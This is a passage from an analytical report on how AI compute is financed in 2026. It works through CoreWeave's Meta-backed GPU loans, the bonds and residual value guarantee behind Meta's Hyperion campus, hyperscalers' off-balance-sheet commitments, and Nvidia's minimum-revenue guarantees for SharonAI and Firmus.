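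Nishball and colleagues treat the 0.9 points as the price of this delivery risk. A rough calculation shows what that would mean:

extra interest per year ≈ yearly chance of failure × share of the loan lost

If lenders expected to lose half their money when CoreWeave failed to deliver, the 0.9 points of extra interest would imply a 1.8 percent chance of failure each year, or about 9 percent over five years. Their actual estimate is probably lower, because some of the extra interest compensates them for holding a loan that is harder to sell than a Meta bond.

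The agreement also limits what lenders could lose. If CoreWeave seriously breaches the Meta contract or goes bankrupt, a "cash trap" keeps the vehicle's surplus cash from passing to CoreWeave. But if CoreWeave collapsed, somebody would still have to keep the machines working for Meta to go on paying.

Events in late 2026 tested how far a customer's credit can protect a loan from a neocloud's troubles. CoreWeave had sold dollar bonds in June at a yield of 9.675 percent. By mid-October they yielded about 15 percent, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). The company's shares lost more than 40 percent of their value in a month, which *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) links to fears that rising interest rates had made capital harder to raise. CoreWeave still began preparing a second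 loan backed by a Meta contract.

| | Mid-2026 comparison | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's five-year bonds | About 5.0% | 5.85% |
| CoreWeave's loan backed by a Meta contract | About 5.9% | 7% to 7.5%, in early talks |
| CoreWeave's unsecured bonds | About 10% | 17.9% |

CoreWeave's unsecured rate rose by about 8 points, while the rate on its Meta-backed borrowing rose by 1.1 to 1.6 points, of which Meta's own rate accounts for 0.85. The comparison is approximate because the bonds and loans have different maturities, but the gap between the two increases is far too large for maturity to explain. Lenders were still pricing the Meta-backed debt mainly on Meta's credit.

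Lenders did charge more for CoreWeave's part in the deal. 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026) reports that the final six-year, $4.35 billion loan cost 3 percentage points over the benchmark, up from 2.25 in March. The vehicle received only $98.75 for every $100 it has to repay. Investors ordered more than $10 billion of the loan, so it sold easily at that price. The higher margin makes sense, because a neocloud that is short of money is more likely to finish late. The new loan has some protection against this, because the money was to stay in escrow until CoreWeave bought GPUs for a data center in Dalton, Georgia, according to *CoreWeave Lines Up a $4.5 Billion Meta-Backed Loan at 7%* (Faisal, 2026).

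### Why a few points of interest matter so much

In SemiAnalysis's model, raising a neocloud's cost of funding from 5.62 to 10 percent cuts its pre-tax margin from 14.8 to 5.4 percent.

The margin falls by more than the rate rises because the neocloud owes more than it earns in a year. If the model changes nothing except the interest rate, its results imply an average debt of about 2.15 times annual revenue:

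9.4 ÷ 4.38 ≈ 2.15

Each extra point of interest then costs 2.15 percent of revenue. Before interest, the neocloud earns about 27 cents per dollar of revenue. Interest takes 12 of those cents at the lower rate and 21.5 at the higher one. Profit therefore disappears at an interest rate of about 12.5 percent, well below the 17.9 percent investors demanded on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds in November.

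The owner's stake is also small compared with the debt. On the $75 loan in the earlier example, an extra 4.38 percentage points of interest costs $3.29 in the first year, or 13 percent of the owner's $25. If the neocloud had borrowed only $25, the extra interest would be $1.10, or 1.5 percent of a $75 stake. Borrowing lets a neocloud buy four times as many GPUs as its own money would, but also makes the business much more sensitive to the interest rate.

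This helps explain why neoclouds have kept to long contracts with large customers. A neocloud that wants to rent to many smaller customers on short terms usually has to fund the GPUs with unsecured debt. In mid-2026, a leading neocloud would have paid about 4 percentage points more in interest on that debt, and smaller ones would have paid even more.

### The deadlock for everyone else

Hyperscalers can sign only so many five-year contracts, because each one adds to the payments they have already committed to. AI labs can often commit for three years or longer, but few other customers can.

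Start-ups usually want a large cluster for a short time, to make enough progress to raise their next round of funding. According to Nishball and colleagues, companies that run AI models for other businesses refuse to sign for more than a year and would rather go without the GPUs. They can't predict how much computing their own customers will buy, and a long contract could leave them paying for old chips after competitors have moved to newer ones.

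A one-year contract gives a lender little security. In the earlier example, the neocloud still owes $61.70 of its $75 loan when the first year ends. To repay the rest, it must find new customers at a high enough price, and nobody knows how quickly newer chips will push that price down.

A neocloud needs capital, customers and data center space, which Nishball and colleagues call the "AI Project Trinity", and it often struggles to get any of the three before it has the others. A hyperscaler's contract makes this much easier. GPU loans run for five or six years, and Cape Fear Advisors cites an analysis of landlords' filings that puts the leases behind CoreWeave's contracts at 12 to 15 years. A neocloud serving start-ups on one-year contracts would have to take on both the loan and the lease with only a year of income assured. Lenders and landlords therefore hold back, which leaves the neocloud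 with no GPUs to offer the start-ups.

CoreWeave has customers willing to pay more for short contracts. It told investors that these bring in more than $40 million per megawatt a year, compared with $20 million to $25 million on contracts of four or five years. At those prices, two years of short-term rental earn at least as much as about three years on a long contract. A lender could reasonably finance GPUs on that basis if it expected the prices to last. Fortune (2026) reports chief executive Michael Intrator's claim that even CoreWeave's older chips were renting in August at prices last seen years earlier. But Intrator has an interest in lenders believing this, and a price set during a shortage is weak security for a five-year loan.

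Some customers get around the deadlock by paying in advance. The few neoclouds that still offered one-year contracts in mid-2026 sometimes asked for the full price up front, which could cover the entire cost of the cluster. In that case, the customer finances the cluster in place of a lender. Paying up front suits a start-up that has just raised a lot of money, but it uses cash the start-up may need for staff and research.

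CoreWeave's August 2026 loan, DDTL 5.5, runs for about five years, while its customer contracts average about three, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026). Earlier loans had contracts that lasted until the debt matured. Kirkland, which advised CoreWeave on the deal, takes the change as a sign that lenders are confident in long-term demand for GPUs.

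The lenders still financed no more than 70 percent of the equipment's cost, compared with 90 percent for the Meta-backed loan, and CoreWeave guaranteed the debt. Their risk depends on how fast the vehicle repays, but CoreWeave left the repayment schedule out of its public filings. A borrower making equal yearly payments on a five-year loan at 6 percent interest would still owe about 44 percent of the principal when a three-year contract ended. Even this loan would do little for a start-up that wants GPUs for six months.

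### CoreWeave's finances in late 2026

CoreWeave's revenue reached $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 168 percent from a year earlier, but its net loss grew from $110 million to $709 million. Its interest costs were $846 million and its operating income was $207 million (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). Interest took 23 percent of revenue, slightly more than in SemiAnalysis's 10 percent case, and operating income covered only about a quarter of the interest. This is partly because CoreWeave pays interest on some equipment before customers can use it.

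Loans against customer contracts are the standard way to finance a GPU cluster, but most of CoreWeave's new borrowing in the first nine months of 2026 took other forms. Net debt in the vehicles that hold these loans rose by $8.0 billion, while borrowing by the parent company and credit from equipment suppliers rose by $17.9 billion. CoreWeave's total debt was about $46.9 billion at the end of September, up from $35.6 billion in June, and loans against customer contracts made up about 38 percent of it.

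This is because the vehicles pay for only part of the business. The parent must fund the rest of the equipment, company overheads and the interest on its own bonds. Each vehicle's cash goes to that vehicle's lenders before any of it reaches the parent and its lenders. The low rate on a Meta-backed loan therefore depends partly on others accepting greater risk at the parent.

The parent can no longer borrow cheaply to fill that role. Its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said in November that CoreWeave did not intend to issue more unsecured parent debt through 2027 at current yields. The company plans to rely mainly on loans against contracts, credit from suppliers, its own cash flow and customers' prepayments. It expected about $9 billion in prepayments over the following three months. Nvidia also promised in 2025 to buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others.

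CoreWeave had $132.5 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of September, up from $104 billion in June, and says 98 percent of its revenue comes from take-or-pay contracts. This is a strong position if it delivers on time, but some of the contracts are less firm than the total suggests. In the third quarter, CoreWeave stopped counting $1.9 billion of prepayments as deferred revenue (payment for services it still has to provide) because the contracts behind them had become cancellable. The company says it is meeting the terms of its loans, and it has disclosed no cash traps, refunds or terminations.

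CoreWeave owes $10.97 billion of principal in 2027, up from the $6.18 billion it had reported three months earlier. Interest at the third quarter's pace would add $3.4 billion, bringing the total to about $14.4 billion before CoreWeave pays for electricity, rent or new GPUs. According to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026), the company expects to end 2026 with revenue running at $20 billion to $21 billion a year. Even if it reaches that target, it will probably have to refinance some of the debt due in 2027.

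## Meta's Hyperion campus: borrowing against a building

CoreWeave's loans pay for chips and mature in five or six years. Developers finance the buildings that house the chips with much longer debt. The largest example is Hyperion, a 2-gigawatt campus that Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital took a majority stake in the campus, and a special-purpose vehicle called Beignet Investor sold $27.3 billion of bonds.

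### The owners and the lenders

Meta started construction in December 2024 as the sole owner. Under the joint venture announced in Meta (2025), Blue Owl's funds held 80 percent and Meta held 20 percent, and each side agreed to pay its share of about $27 billion in development costs. That sum covers the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, but not the computers. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, the computers for a campus this size would cost about $58 billion more.

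Blue Owl's funds paid in about $7 billion at the start. Meta, which had contributed land and half-finished buildings, received about $3 billion from the venture. Much of the $7 billion was probably borrowed, because Van Nieuwerburgh puts the price of Blue Owl's stake at only $2.5 billion.

The bonds pay 6.58 percent interest and mature on May 30, 2049, according to MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), a compilation of deal documents and press reports. S&P, the only agency to rate them, gave them an A+, one notch below Meta's own rating. In the lecture slides *Data Centers*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) calls the issue the largest single investment-grade bond in American history. The bonds raised more than Blue Owl's $21.6 billion share of the construction cost. Much of the difference probably covers interest of about $1.8 billion a year, because the campus will earn no rent until 2029.

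Pimco, whose chief executive later warned about excessive AI financing, bought nearly $18 billion of the bonds, or about two-thirds. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Within about a week, the price rose from 100 to more than 110 cents on the dollar, giving Pimco a paper profit of roughly $2 billion, according to The Real Deal's *Pimco rakes in $2B windfall on Meta’s data center debt* (2025).

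Meta pays for this financing through its rent. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the bonds yielded 1.2 percentage points more than Meta's unsecured debt, which adds $5.7 billion of interest over their life. The price rise then cut their yield to 5.68 percent. If the yield on Meta's unsecured debt stayed about the same, three-quarters of the difference disappeared almost at once. Meta therefore seems to have paid too much, perhaps because it was raising a very large sum from a small number of buyers.

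### Long bonds on a short lease

Meta's leases begin in 2029 and run for four years, with options to renew for up to 20 years in total. At each renewal date, Meta can give up some or all of the campus. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Meta put the rent for the first four years at $12.31 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year.

The bonds repay principal gradually. Suppose that Beignet makes equal yearly payments over the 20 years from 2029:

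yearly payment = 27.3 × 0.0658 ÷ (1 − 1.0658⁻²⁰) ≈ $2.5 billion

If all the rent went to bondholders, it would cover this about 1.2 times. MTS gives a second-hand estimate of 1.12 for the actual ratio. Both are below the 1.3 that banks want for new GPU loans, which suggests bondholders rely heavily on Meta's credit. Meta also carries the risk of delays and cost overruns during construction.

Rent from the first lease isn't enough to repay the bonds. In this example, Beignet still owes about $24 billion in 2033, when Meta can leave. No lender would offer an A+ rate on an empty building in rural Louisiana, so Meta added a residual value guarantee.

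### What bondholders receive if Meta leaves

The guarantee applies if Meta ends or declines to renew a lease, the property is worth less than a set amount, and certain other conditions hold. Meta has not made those conditions public. It then pays the difference:

Meta's payment = guaranteed value − value of the property at that time

If the property is worth more than the guaranteed value, Meta pays nothing. Van Nieuwerburgh adds that Meta's departure triggers a sale of the property and that the amounts are large enough to repay the bonds.

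The guaranteed value starts at about $28 billion for the whole campus and declines over time. The yearly figures aren't public, but MTS cites an analysis by JPMorgan's Michael Cembalest that found the guaranteed value always exceeds the remaining debt. The table assumes that the margin stays at its initial level, about 2.6 percent of the remaining debt, and that the campus is worth only $10 billion whenever Meta leaves.

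| Meta leaves in | Bonds still owed | Guaranteed value | Meta pays | Payment plus sale price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | $24.2 billion | $24.8 billion | $14.8 billion | $24.8 billion |
| 2037 | $20.3 billion | $20.8 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.8 billion |
| 2041 | $15.1 billion | $15.5 billion | $5.5 billion | $15.5 billion |
| 2045 | $8.5 billion | $8.7 billion | $0 | $10.0 billion |

Bondholders get all their principal back in every row. Without the guarantee, they would recover only about 41 cents on the dollar in 2033. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation, so it should last until Meta's final chance to leave, in 2045. If Meta renews then, it owes rent until the bonds mature in 2049.

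The guarantee also gives Meta a reason to stay. In the example, leaving in 2033 costs $14.8 billion. Staying four more years at the same rent and then leaving costs $12.3 billion in rent plus $10.8 billion under the guarantee. Staying therefore costs Meta $8.3 billion more than leaving in 2033, about a third less than the rent for those four years.

Bondholders could still lose money in two ways. First, Meta's filing measures the shortfall against the property's fair value, which may exceed the price a buyer pays. If an appraiser valued the campus at $12 billion in 2033 and it sold for $10 billion, Meta would pay $12.8 billion and bondholders would be about $1.4 billion short. Second, Meta might be unable to pay. That looks very unlikely today, but a collapse in AI demand could hurt Meta's finances and the campus's value at the same time.

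### Why the debt is not on Meta's balance sheet

American accounting rules sometimes require a company to consolidate a vehicle it doesn't fully own, which means reporting the vehicle's assets and debts as its own. The company must do so if it bears a significant share of the possible gains or losses and has power over the activities that matter most to the vehicle's economic performance. Meta could lose a great deal on Hyperion, so its case for not consolidating the vehicle depends on showing that it lacks that power.

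Meta manages the construction and will manage the property. But it concluded that the most important decisions are about remarketing the campus, such as negotiating with new tenants and selling buildings, and that it doesn't control those. This is debatable, because nobody will need to make those decisions unless Meta leaves. But there is some logic to it, because the venture's income hardly varies while Meta is paying a fixed rent, so the main uncertainty is what the campus will be worth afterwards.

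Meta's auditor, EY, accepted this conclusion but listed it as a critical audit matter in its report on the 2025 accounts. Auditors use that label for important items that require especially difficult judgment, and it doesn't mean they object to the accounts. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion column in a capital markets magazine, quotes EY calling the work "especially challenging due to the significant judgment required". It argues that another auditor could reach the opposite conclusion, so companies can't safely copy the deal.

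They seem willing to try. BIS already describes vehicles broadly like this one as common. In March 2026, Meta approved a plan to contribute $1.48 billion of data center assets to a third party to develop data centers together. MTS also mentions reports of a similar vehicle of about $13 billion for a Meta campus in Texas.

Accounting rules treat Meta's rent and its guarantee separately. Once the lease starts, Meta will have to record the first four years of rent as a liability. It must include later years only if it is reasonably certain to renew, which Van Nieuwerburgh takes to mean a probability of at least 70 percent. It must record a liability for the guarantee only if a payment is probable, and Meta says a payment is not probable.

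Suppose Meta has a 60 percent chance of renewing its lease. That is too low for Meta to record the later rent, and the 40 percent chance of leaving is too low for it to record the guarantee. Van Nieuwerburgh calls this a "probability vacuum", because Meta records neither obligation even though one of them is certain to arise. That slightly overstates the case, since Meta could leave and owe nothing if the campus kept its value. But if the campus lost most of its value, Meta would have to pay either more rent or the guarantee.

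Meta discloses the obligation in the notes to its accounts, where it put its maximum possible loss on the venture at $45.99 billion as of March 31, 2026. The total consists of the $12.31 billion of rent, the $28 billion guarantee, Meta's $2.37 billion investment and about $3.3 billion that it still has to contribute. Meta couldn't easily lose the full amount, because the guarantee will have shrunk by the time Meta has paid four years of rent.

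Credit rating agencies make their own adjustments to reported debt, and they disagree about this deal. S&P leaves the guarantee out of Meta's debt and, according to MTS, will count eight years of rent once the lease begins. A Moody's analyst told IFR that the accounting was "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction".

### Higher leverage on the campus

Van Nieuwerburgh argues that these vehicles increase borrowing against each asset while the tenant's reported leverage stays low. Beignet's $27.3 billion of debt is about 90 percent of Hyperion's $30.4 billion of financing. At the end of 2025, Meta's own debt was 25 percent of its capital at book value, and 4 percent with its shares counted at market value. If Meta had borrowed 25 percent of the $30.4 billion, the campus would have added about $7.6 billion of debt. Because equity provided only about 10 percent of the financing,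 a fall of just over 10 percent in the campus's value would wipe out the owners' stake.

MTS cites Cembalest's report that Meta promised Blue Owl a minimum return on its ownership stake. The promise doesn't appear in Meta's announcement, but if the report is right, Blue Owl's investment is much closer to a loan than to ordinary equity.

Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepts the higher interest cost to protect its share price. Investors pay more for a dollar of profit from a software company than from an infrastructure company, and a balance sheet full of buildings and debt would make Meta look more like an infrastructure company. IFR's columnist doubts that the arrangement was worth the trouble, since Meta had plenty of room to borrow directly.

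Defenders of such deals point to the strength of the tenant. Meta's net income in the first quarter of 2026 was $26.8 billion, almost as much as the bond issue. It had $58.75 billion of long-term debt, so adding Beignet's bonds would have brought the total to about $86 billion, which Meta could clearly support. The 90 percent figure is therefore a better indication of how little Blue Owl has at stake than of the chance of default.

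They also argue that the campus will stay useful after its first chips are obsolete. kendoble (2026), a commercial real estate practitioner, expects the shell, power and cooling to hold their value, and thinks the electrical capacity may be the most durable asset. New grid connections take four years on average, so a site that already has one should interest other companies. Van Nieuwerburgh, setting out the optimistic case, adds that data center vacancy is at a record low and many other users would want the space.

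This is a good argument for the land and the power connection, but a weaker one for everything else on site. Amazon expects its heavy equipment to last ten to thirteen years, so if Hyperion's is similar, much of it will need replacing before 2049. Data center owners often build for one tenant's needs, and a new tenant might have to pay for a different cooling system. Few companies could use 2 gigawatts in one place. Van Nieuwerburgh expects that in a downturn, hyperscalers would move work from leased buildings to ones they own, which would put several large campuses on the market at once.

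The tenants are also taking on new obligations quickly, and Hyperion is a small part of what Meta has promised to pay. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) predicts negative free operating cash flow for the six largest hyperscalers in both 2026 and 2027.

### Commitments outside reported debt

A company that signs a lease for an unfinished data center records no liability until the lease begins. Until then, it only has to disclose the future payments in the notes to its financial statements. Moody's (2026) found $662 billion of such payments at the hyperscalers at the end of 2025, up from $231 billion a year earlier. The $662 billion equaled 113 percent of their debt as Moody's measures it. Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* cites an S&P figure of about $675 billion without a date. The two figures are close, so they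 probably describe the same period.

Both were out of date by August 2026, when a Reuters analysis by Murugaboopathy put the total for five companies at about $1.16 trillion. Microsoft had the most, at $329.1 billion. Meta's total had grown from $182.88 billion in March to $278.99 billion, and the company signed another $68 billion of leases in July.

Purchase commitments are promises to buy chips, memory, networking gear and other supplies. Together with the leases, they make up most of the $3.1 trillion in off-balance-sheet obligations mentioned earlier. That figure comes from 许's account of Bank of America's research, but it may not be the bank's own. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) attributes a total of roughly $3 trillion, with the same two main components, to Morgan Stanley. That total includes obligations of Nvidia and Broadcom, which are not hyperscalers.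 KBRA (2026), another rating agency, also counted guarantees and reached $3.2 trillion for the same seven companies, up from $575 billion at the end of 2024.

| Estimate | Date | What it includes | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | End of 2025 | Hyperscalers' leases signed but not started | $662 billion |
| S&P, in Chicago Booth | Undated | Hyperscalers' leases signed but not started | About $675 billion |
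| Murugaboopathy | August 2026 | Five companies' leases signed but not started | About $1.16 trillion |
| Morgan Stanley, in Axios | August 2026 | Seven companies: $1.1 trillion of leases, $1.7 trillion of purchases, other commitments | About $3 trillion |
| Bank of America research, in 许 | September 2026 | Mainly $1.1 trillion of leases and $1.7 trillion of purchases | $3.1 trillion |
| KBRA | August 2026 | Seven companies' commitments and the most they could owe on guarantees | $3.2 trillion |

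Much of the recent growth comes from purchase commitments. Google's alone reached $707 billion in mid-2026, up from $72.5 billion in 2025. Some of these contracts may change, because a supplier may prefer to renegotiate with a large customer rather than sue it.

These totals aren't comparable with debt. The companies will receive computers and buildings in return for the money, and the lease figures add up future payments without discounting them. A 15-year lease at $1 billion a year counts as $15 billion, but at a 6 percent interest rate those payments are worth about $9.7 billion on the day the lease starts. Lease totals can also be too low. Hyperion adds $12.31 billion to Meta's, although Beignet borrowed more than twice that amount, backed by Meta's lease and guarantee.

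## SharonAI and Firmus: Nvidia's minimum-revenue guarantees

Meta's promise to pay supports both CoreWeave's March loan and the Hyperion bonds. Most companies that want GPUs don't have credit that lenders would accept in place of Meta's, so in 2026 Nvidia began offering its own credit as support. It sells GPUs to a neocloud and promises to buy the computing capacity at a set minimum price if other customers don't. The first two neoclouds to announce deals under this program were SharonAI, in Australia, and Firmus, for a campus in Indonesia.

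### How the guarantee works

The guarantee usually lasts six years. Nvidia and the neocloud agree in advance on a floor price per GPU-hour for each year. The neocloud can then rent its GPUs to anyone, for as short a period as it likes. If it can't find customers, Nvidia buys the capacity at the floor price. If it rents the GPUs for more than the floor, it keeps the rent up to the floor and shares the rest with Nvidia. Each neocloud negotiates its own floor prices and split.

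Nishball and colleagues give an example for a GB300 GPU that a neocloud rents out one year at a time. In the first year the rent is $6.75 an hour, the floor is $3.68, and Nvidia's share of the difference is 40 percent:

rent above the floor = 6.75 − 3.68 = $3.07

Nvidia's share = 0.40 × 3.07 ≈ $1.23

neocloud's revenue = 6.75 − 1.23 = $5.52

The same terms produce very different results at lower rents. The last column assumes that Nvidia can resell at the market rent any capacity it has to buy.

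| Market rent per hour in year 1 | Neocloud receives | Nvidia gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| $6.75 | $5.52 | +$1.23 |
| $5.00 | $4.47 | +$0.53 |
| $3.68 | $3.68 | $0 |
| $2.50 | $3.68 | −$1.18 |

In effect, Nvidia insures the neocloud against low rents and collects a premium only when rents are high. Nvidia would have to pay out only if first-year rents fell by more than about 45 percent.

Over the full six years, Nvidia takes about 18 percent of the rent in this example, and the floor averages $2.36. Those two numbers imply an average market rent of about $4.29:

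0.40 × (average rent − 2.36) = 0.18 × average rent

The neocloud would keep about $3.52 of that. A customer signing a fixed six-year contract in mid-2026 would have paid about $4.00, so a neocloud that can get such a contract has little reason to want the guarantee. This comparison slightly understates the value of one-year rentals, because they bring in more of the money in the early years. Nishball and colleagues add that renting guaranteed GPUs to one customer for six years would defeat the purpose of the program, which is to supply customers who can't commit for that long.

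Their model gives these yearly returns:

| Case | Modeled return per year |
|---|---|
| One-year rentals, no guarantee | 40.7% |
| One-year rentals with Nvidia's guarantee | 25.4% |
| Nvidia buys the capacity at the floor price | Zero or slightly negative |

Few neoclouds could earn the 40.7 percent return, because lenders would rarely finance the cluster without a guarantee or a long contract. The guarantee therefore costs less than a comparison with that return suggests. Both of the higher returns also depend on rents that start at $6.75, a price from a time of shortage, and then decline at the pace SemiAnalysis expects. The last case, in which the neocloud sells everything to Nvidia, matters most to lenders because the neocloud can still repay its loan, even though its owners make no money.

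### How a bank sizes the loan

Lenders adapt the loans they already make against hyperscalers' contracts, relying on Nvidia's credit rating instead of the hyperscaler's. Patrizio (2026), in *Nvidia’s Next Move?*, describes this as Nvidia substituting its balance sheet for those of the customers. S&P rates Nvidia AA, one notch above Meta.

Nvidia promises to buy computing capacity, not to repay the loan. The bank therefore assumes that no other customer ever appears, and lends only as much as the project could repay from the floor prices alone with a debt service coverage ratio of at least 1.3.

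Suppose a GB300 costs $70,000, including its share of networking, storage and installation, which is slightly more than Van Nieuwerburgh's prices imply. The floor starts at $3.68 an hour and falls by about 18 percent a year, which gives SemiAnalysis's average of $2.36. Space, electricity and staff cost $7,000 a year per GPU. The loan runs for six years at 7 percent interest, and Nvidia pays for all 8,760 hours each year.

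| Year | Floor per hour | Guaranteed revenue | Cash after running costs | Largest loan payment (cash ÷ 1.3) | Loan owed at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.68 | $32,200 | $25,200 | $19,400 | $37,400 |
| 2 | $3.01 | $26,400 | $19,400 | $14,900 | $25,100 |
| 3 | $2.46 | $21,500 | $14,500 | $11,200 | $15,700 |
| 4 | $2.01 | $17,600 | $10,600 | $8,200 | $8,600 |
| 5 | $1.65 | $14,500 | $7,500 | $5,700 | $3,500 |
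| 6 | $1.35 | $11,800 | $4,800 | $3,700 | $0 |
| Total | | $124,000 | $82,000 | $63,100 | |

The bank can lend the value today of the six payments:

loan = 19,400 ÷ 1.07 + 14,900 ÷ 1.07² + … + 3,700 ÷ 1.07⁶ ≈ $53,100

That is 76 percent of the GPU's cost, within the usual range of 70 to 80 percent. The neocloud puts in the other $16,900.

Because the floor falls every year, the loan payments have to fall too. The neocloud repays more than half of the principal in the first two years, when the GPU is most valuable. This protects the bank better than equal yearly payments would.

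If the neocloud rents the GPU for $6.75 an hour in the first year, it has about $41,400 left after Nvidia's share and running costs, or 2.1 times the loan payment. If rents fall to $1.50 an hour by the third year, the GPU would earn about $6,100 after running costs without the guarantee, and the neocloud would owe the bank $11,200. With the guarantee, Nvidia pays $2.46 an hour, and the neocloud can make the payment and have money left over.

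The size of the loan depends more on running costs than on the interest rate. Each extra $1,000 a year in running costs reduces the loan by about $3,700, so a neocloud with expensive electricity has to find much more money of its own. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the bank could still lend $49,600, or 71 percent of the cost.

If Nvidia bought all of the capacity for six years, the owners in this example would get back $18,900 on their $16,900, a return of about 4 percent a year before tax and head-office costs. The project's return is lower in SemiAnalysis's model, probably because the model includes higher costs. If the return were exactly zero, the project's cash over six years would equal the cost of the GPUs, and a coverage ratio of 1.3 in every year would limit the loan to about 65 percent of that cost. Nishball and colleagues write that banks want the 1.3 "particularly for the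 first few years", so banks that lend 70 to 80 percent may be accepting lower coverage in later years, when the chips are older.

SemiAnalysis expects the first of these loans to cost more than the 5.9 percent CoreWeave paid on its Meta-backed loan but less than the 10 percent on its unsecured bonds. Nvidia has a higher credit rating than Meta, so lenders would probably be charging more than they did on the Meta-backed loan because the structure is unfamiliar and many of the neoclouds have never run a cluster of this size. If a neocloud finishes late or runs its machines badly, it has no capacity to sell to Nvidia or anyone else.

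### SharonAI

SharonAI rents space in other companies' data centers in Australia and New Zealand and fills it with Nvidia GPUs. It raised $125 million when it listed on Nasdaq in February 2026. In June it announced a six-year agreement with Nvidia for 72 megawatts of new capacity and up to 40,000 GB300 GPUs. Nvidia sells the GPUs and also takes a share of the cloud revenue. The expected customers are start-ups, businesses and university researchers.

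SharonAI puts the value of the guarantee at $4.88 billion. Its announcement gives no yearly floor prices, but the average follows from the total:

4,880,000,000 ÷ (40,000 GPUs × 6 years × 8,760 hours) ≈ $2.32 per GPU-hour

Nishball and colleagues get $2.33, probably because they started from the rounded total of $4.9 billion. They think most neoclouds will negotiate floors above the $2.36 in their example, so SharonAI's terms seem to be at the low end.

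In its second-quarter results, SharonAI (2026) reported another contract, a five-year, $373 million take-or-pay deal for 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, which belong to the same generation. That works out to about $4.16 per GPU-hour, assuming the price covers only GPU time. Nvidia's floor is about 56 percent of that market price.

The agreement seems to have helped SharonAI raise money, as Nishball and colleagues would predict. Soon after announcing it, the company sold about $900 million of shares and warrants and $700 million of convertible notes, which investors can exchange for shares. Its cash rose from $71 million at the end of 2025 to $1.9 billion at the end of June. At the prices in the example above, 40,000 GPUs would cost $2.8 billion, of which a bank would lend about $2.1 billion. SharonAI could pay the remaining $0.7 billion from its cash, though it also has to buy GPUs for its other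 customers.

SharonAI has raised less from lenders. Sina Finance's *SHARONAI：SHARON AI获得3.56亿美元GPU* (2026), a newsflash from October 1, reports that it obtained a $356 million loan against GPUs at a fixed rate of 9.95 percent. The loan is about an eighth of what the 40,000 GPUs would cost, and the rate is at the top of the range that SemiAnalysis expected for guaranteed clusters. Sina Finance doesn't identify the GPUs that secure the loan. They may well belong to a cluster outside the guarantee, in which case the rate can't be used to judge what Nvidia's promise is worth to a lender.

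By November, SharonAI had about $9.6 billion of contracts, up from $8.8 billion in August. *What Does Sharon AI Do?* (Sean, 2026), an article for an investment website, points out that the total includes the $4.88 billion from Nvidia, valued at the floor price. So about half of the total is money that both companies would rather Nvidia didn't have to pay. If the program works as intended, other customers will pay for those GPUs, probably at higher prices, but SharonAI still has to find those customers.

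SharonAI's capacity figures raise a similar issue, because the company has apparently counted Nvidia as an end customer. In June it said that 102 of its 132 megawatts were "contracted to end customers". Only 60 of the 132 existed before the Nvidia agreement, so at least 42 of the contracted megawatts must be in the new cluster.

The company still has little revenue. It brought in $1.9 million in the second quarter and $9.9 million in the third, when it lost $43.8 million. According to Sean, power is on at all 12 sites with contracted customers, but a customer starts paying only after it has tested and accepted its cluster. Customers have deposited about $0.8 billion, most of which stays in escrow until they accept their clusters.

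The first acceptance came under a separate five-year contract worth about $950 million. It covered the first phase of the deployment and, according to SharonAI, released the customer's cash security from escrow. The company expects 30 of its 129 contracted megawatts to be generating revenue from January 2027, which would raise annual revenue to between $400 million and $450 million, from an annual rate of about $50 million in September. If the 129 megawatts include Nvidia's 72, as the contract total does, at least 42 megawatts of the guaranteed cluster would not yet be generating revenue in January.

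SharonAI has raised its target for mid-2027 from 55,000 GPUs to more than 68,000. At the end of September, it had $1.39 billion of unfinished construction on its books, compared with $89 million of technology equipment in service. A lender to SharonAI should probably worry more about whether the company can get tens of thousands of GPUs working in the next nine months than about GPU rents in 2030.

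### Firmus

Firmus is a former Bitcoin miner that now builds AI data centers. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia-Backed Data Center Builder Firmus Raises $505 Million* (2026) reports that Nvidia took part in Firmus's April funding round, which valued Firmus at $5.5 billion. Nvidia is therefore a shareholder in Firmus as well as its supplier and guarantor.

In June 2026, Firmus announced a partnership with Nvidia that runs through 2034. It centers on a 360-megawatt campus in Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore, with up to 170,000 Nvidia accelerators arriving in 2027 and 2028. The campus is five times the size of SharonAI's guaranteed cluster. DayOne, a data center company based in Singapore, is building it, so Firmus doesn't have to finance construction. BTW Media's *Firmus and DayOne build Nvidia-backed Batam AI campus* says the site will serve many AI companies, while Firmus's Australian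 projects focus on hyperscalers.

Firmus has not published a floor price, but it expects $25 billion to $30 billion from "committed offtake agreements" in the first six years. If all 170,000 accelerators ran for all six years, that would be $2.80 to $3.36 per accelerator per hour, which is above SharonAI's floor but below the market rents in SemiAnalysis's example. The actual hourly figure would be higher because the accelerators will arrive in stages, so some won't run for the full six years.

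It is unclear what the $25 billion to $30 billion consists of. Firmus says the figure is based on customer commitments, but it named no customers. Nishball and colleagues treat it as customer revenue, part of which will go to Nvidia. Judging by SharonAI's accounts, some of it may instead be Nvidia's own guarantee. This matters to a lender, because in that case Firmus has mainly found a guarantor rather than customers for the campus.

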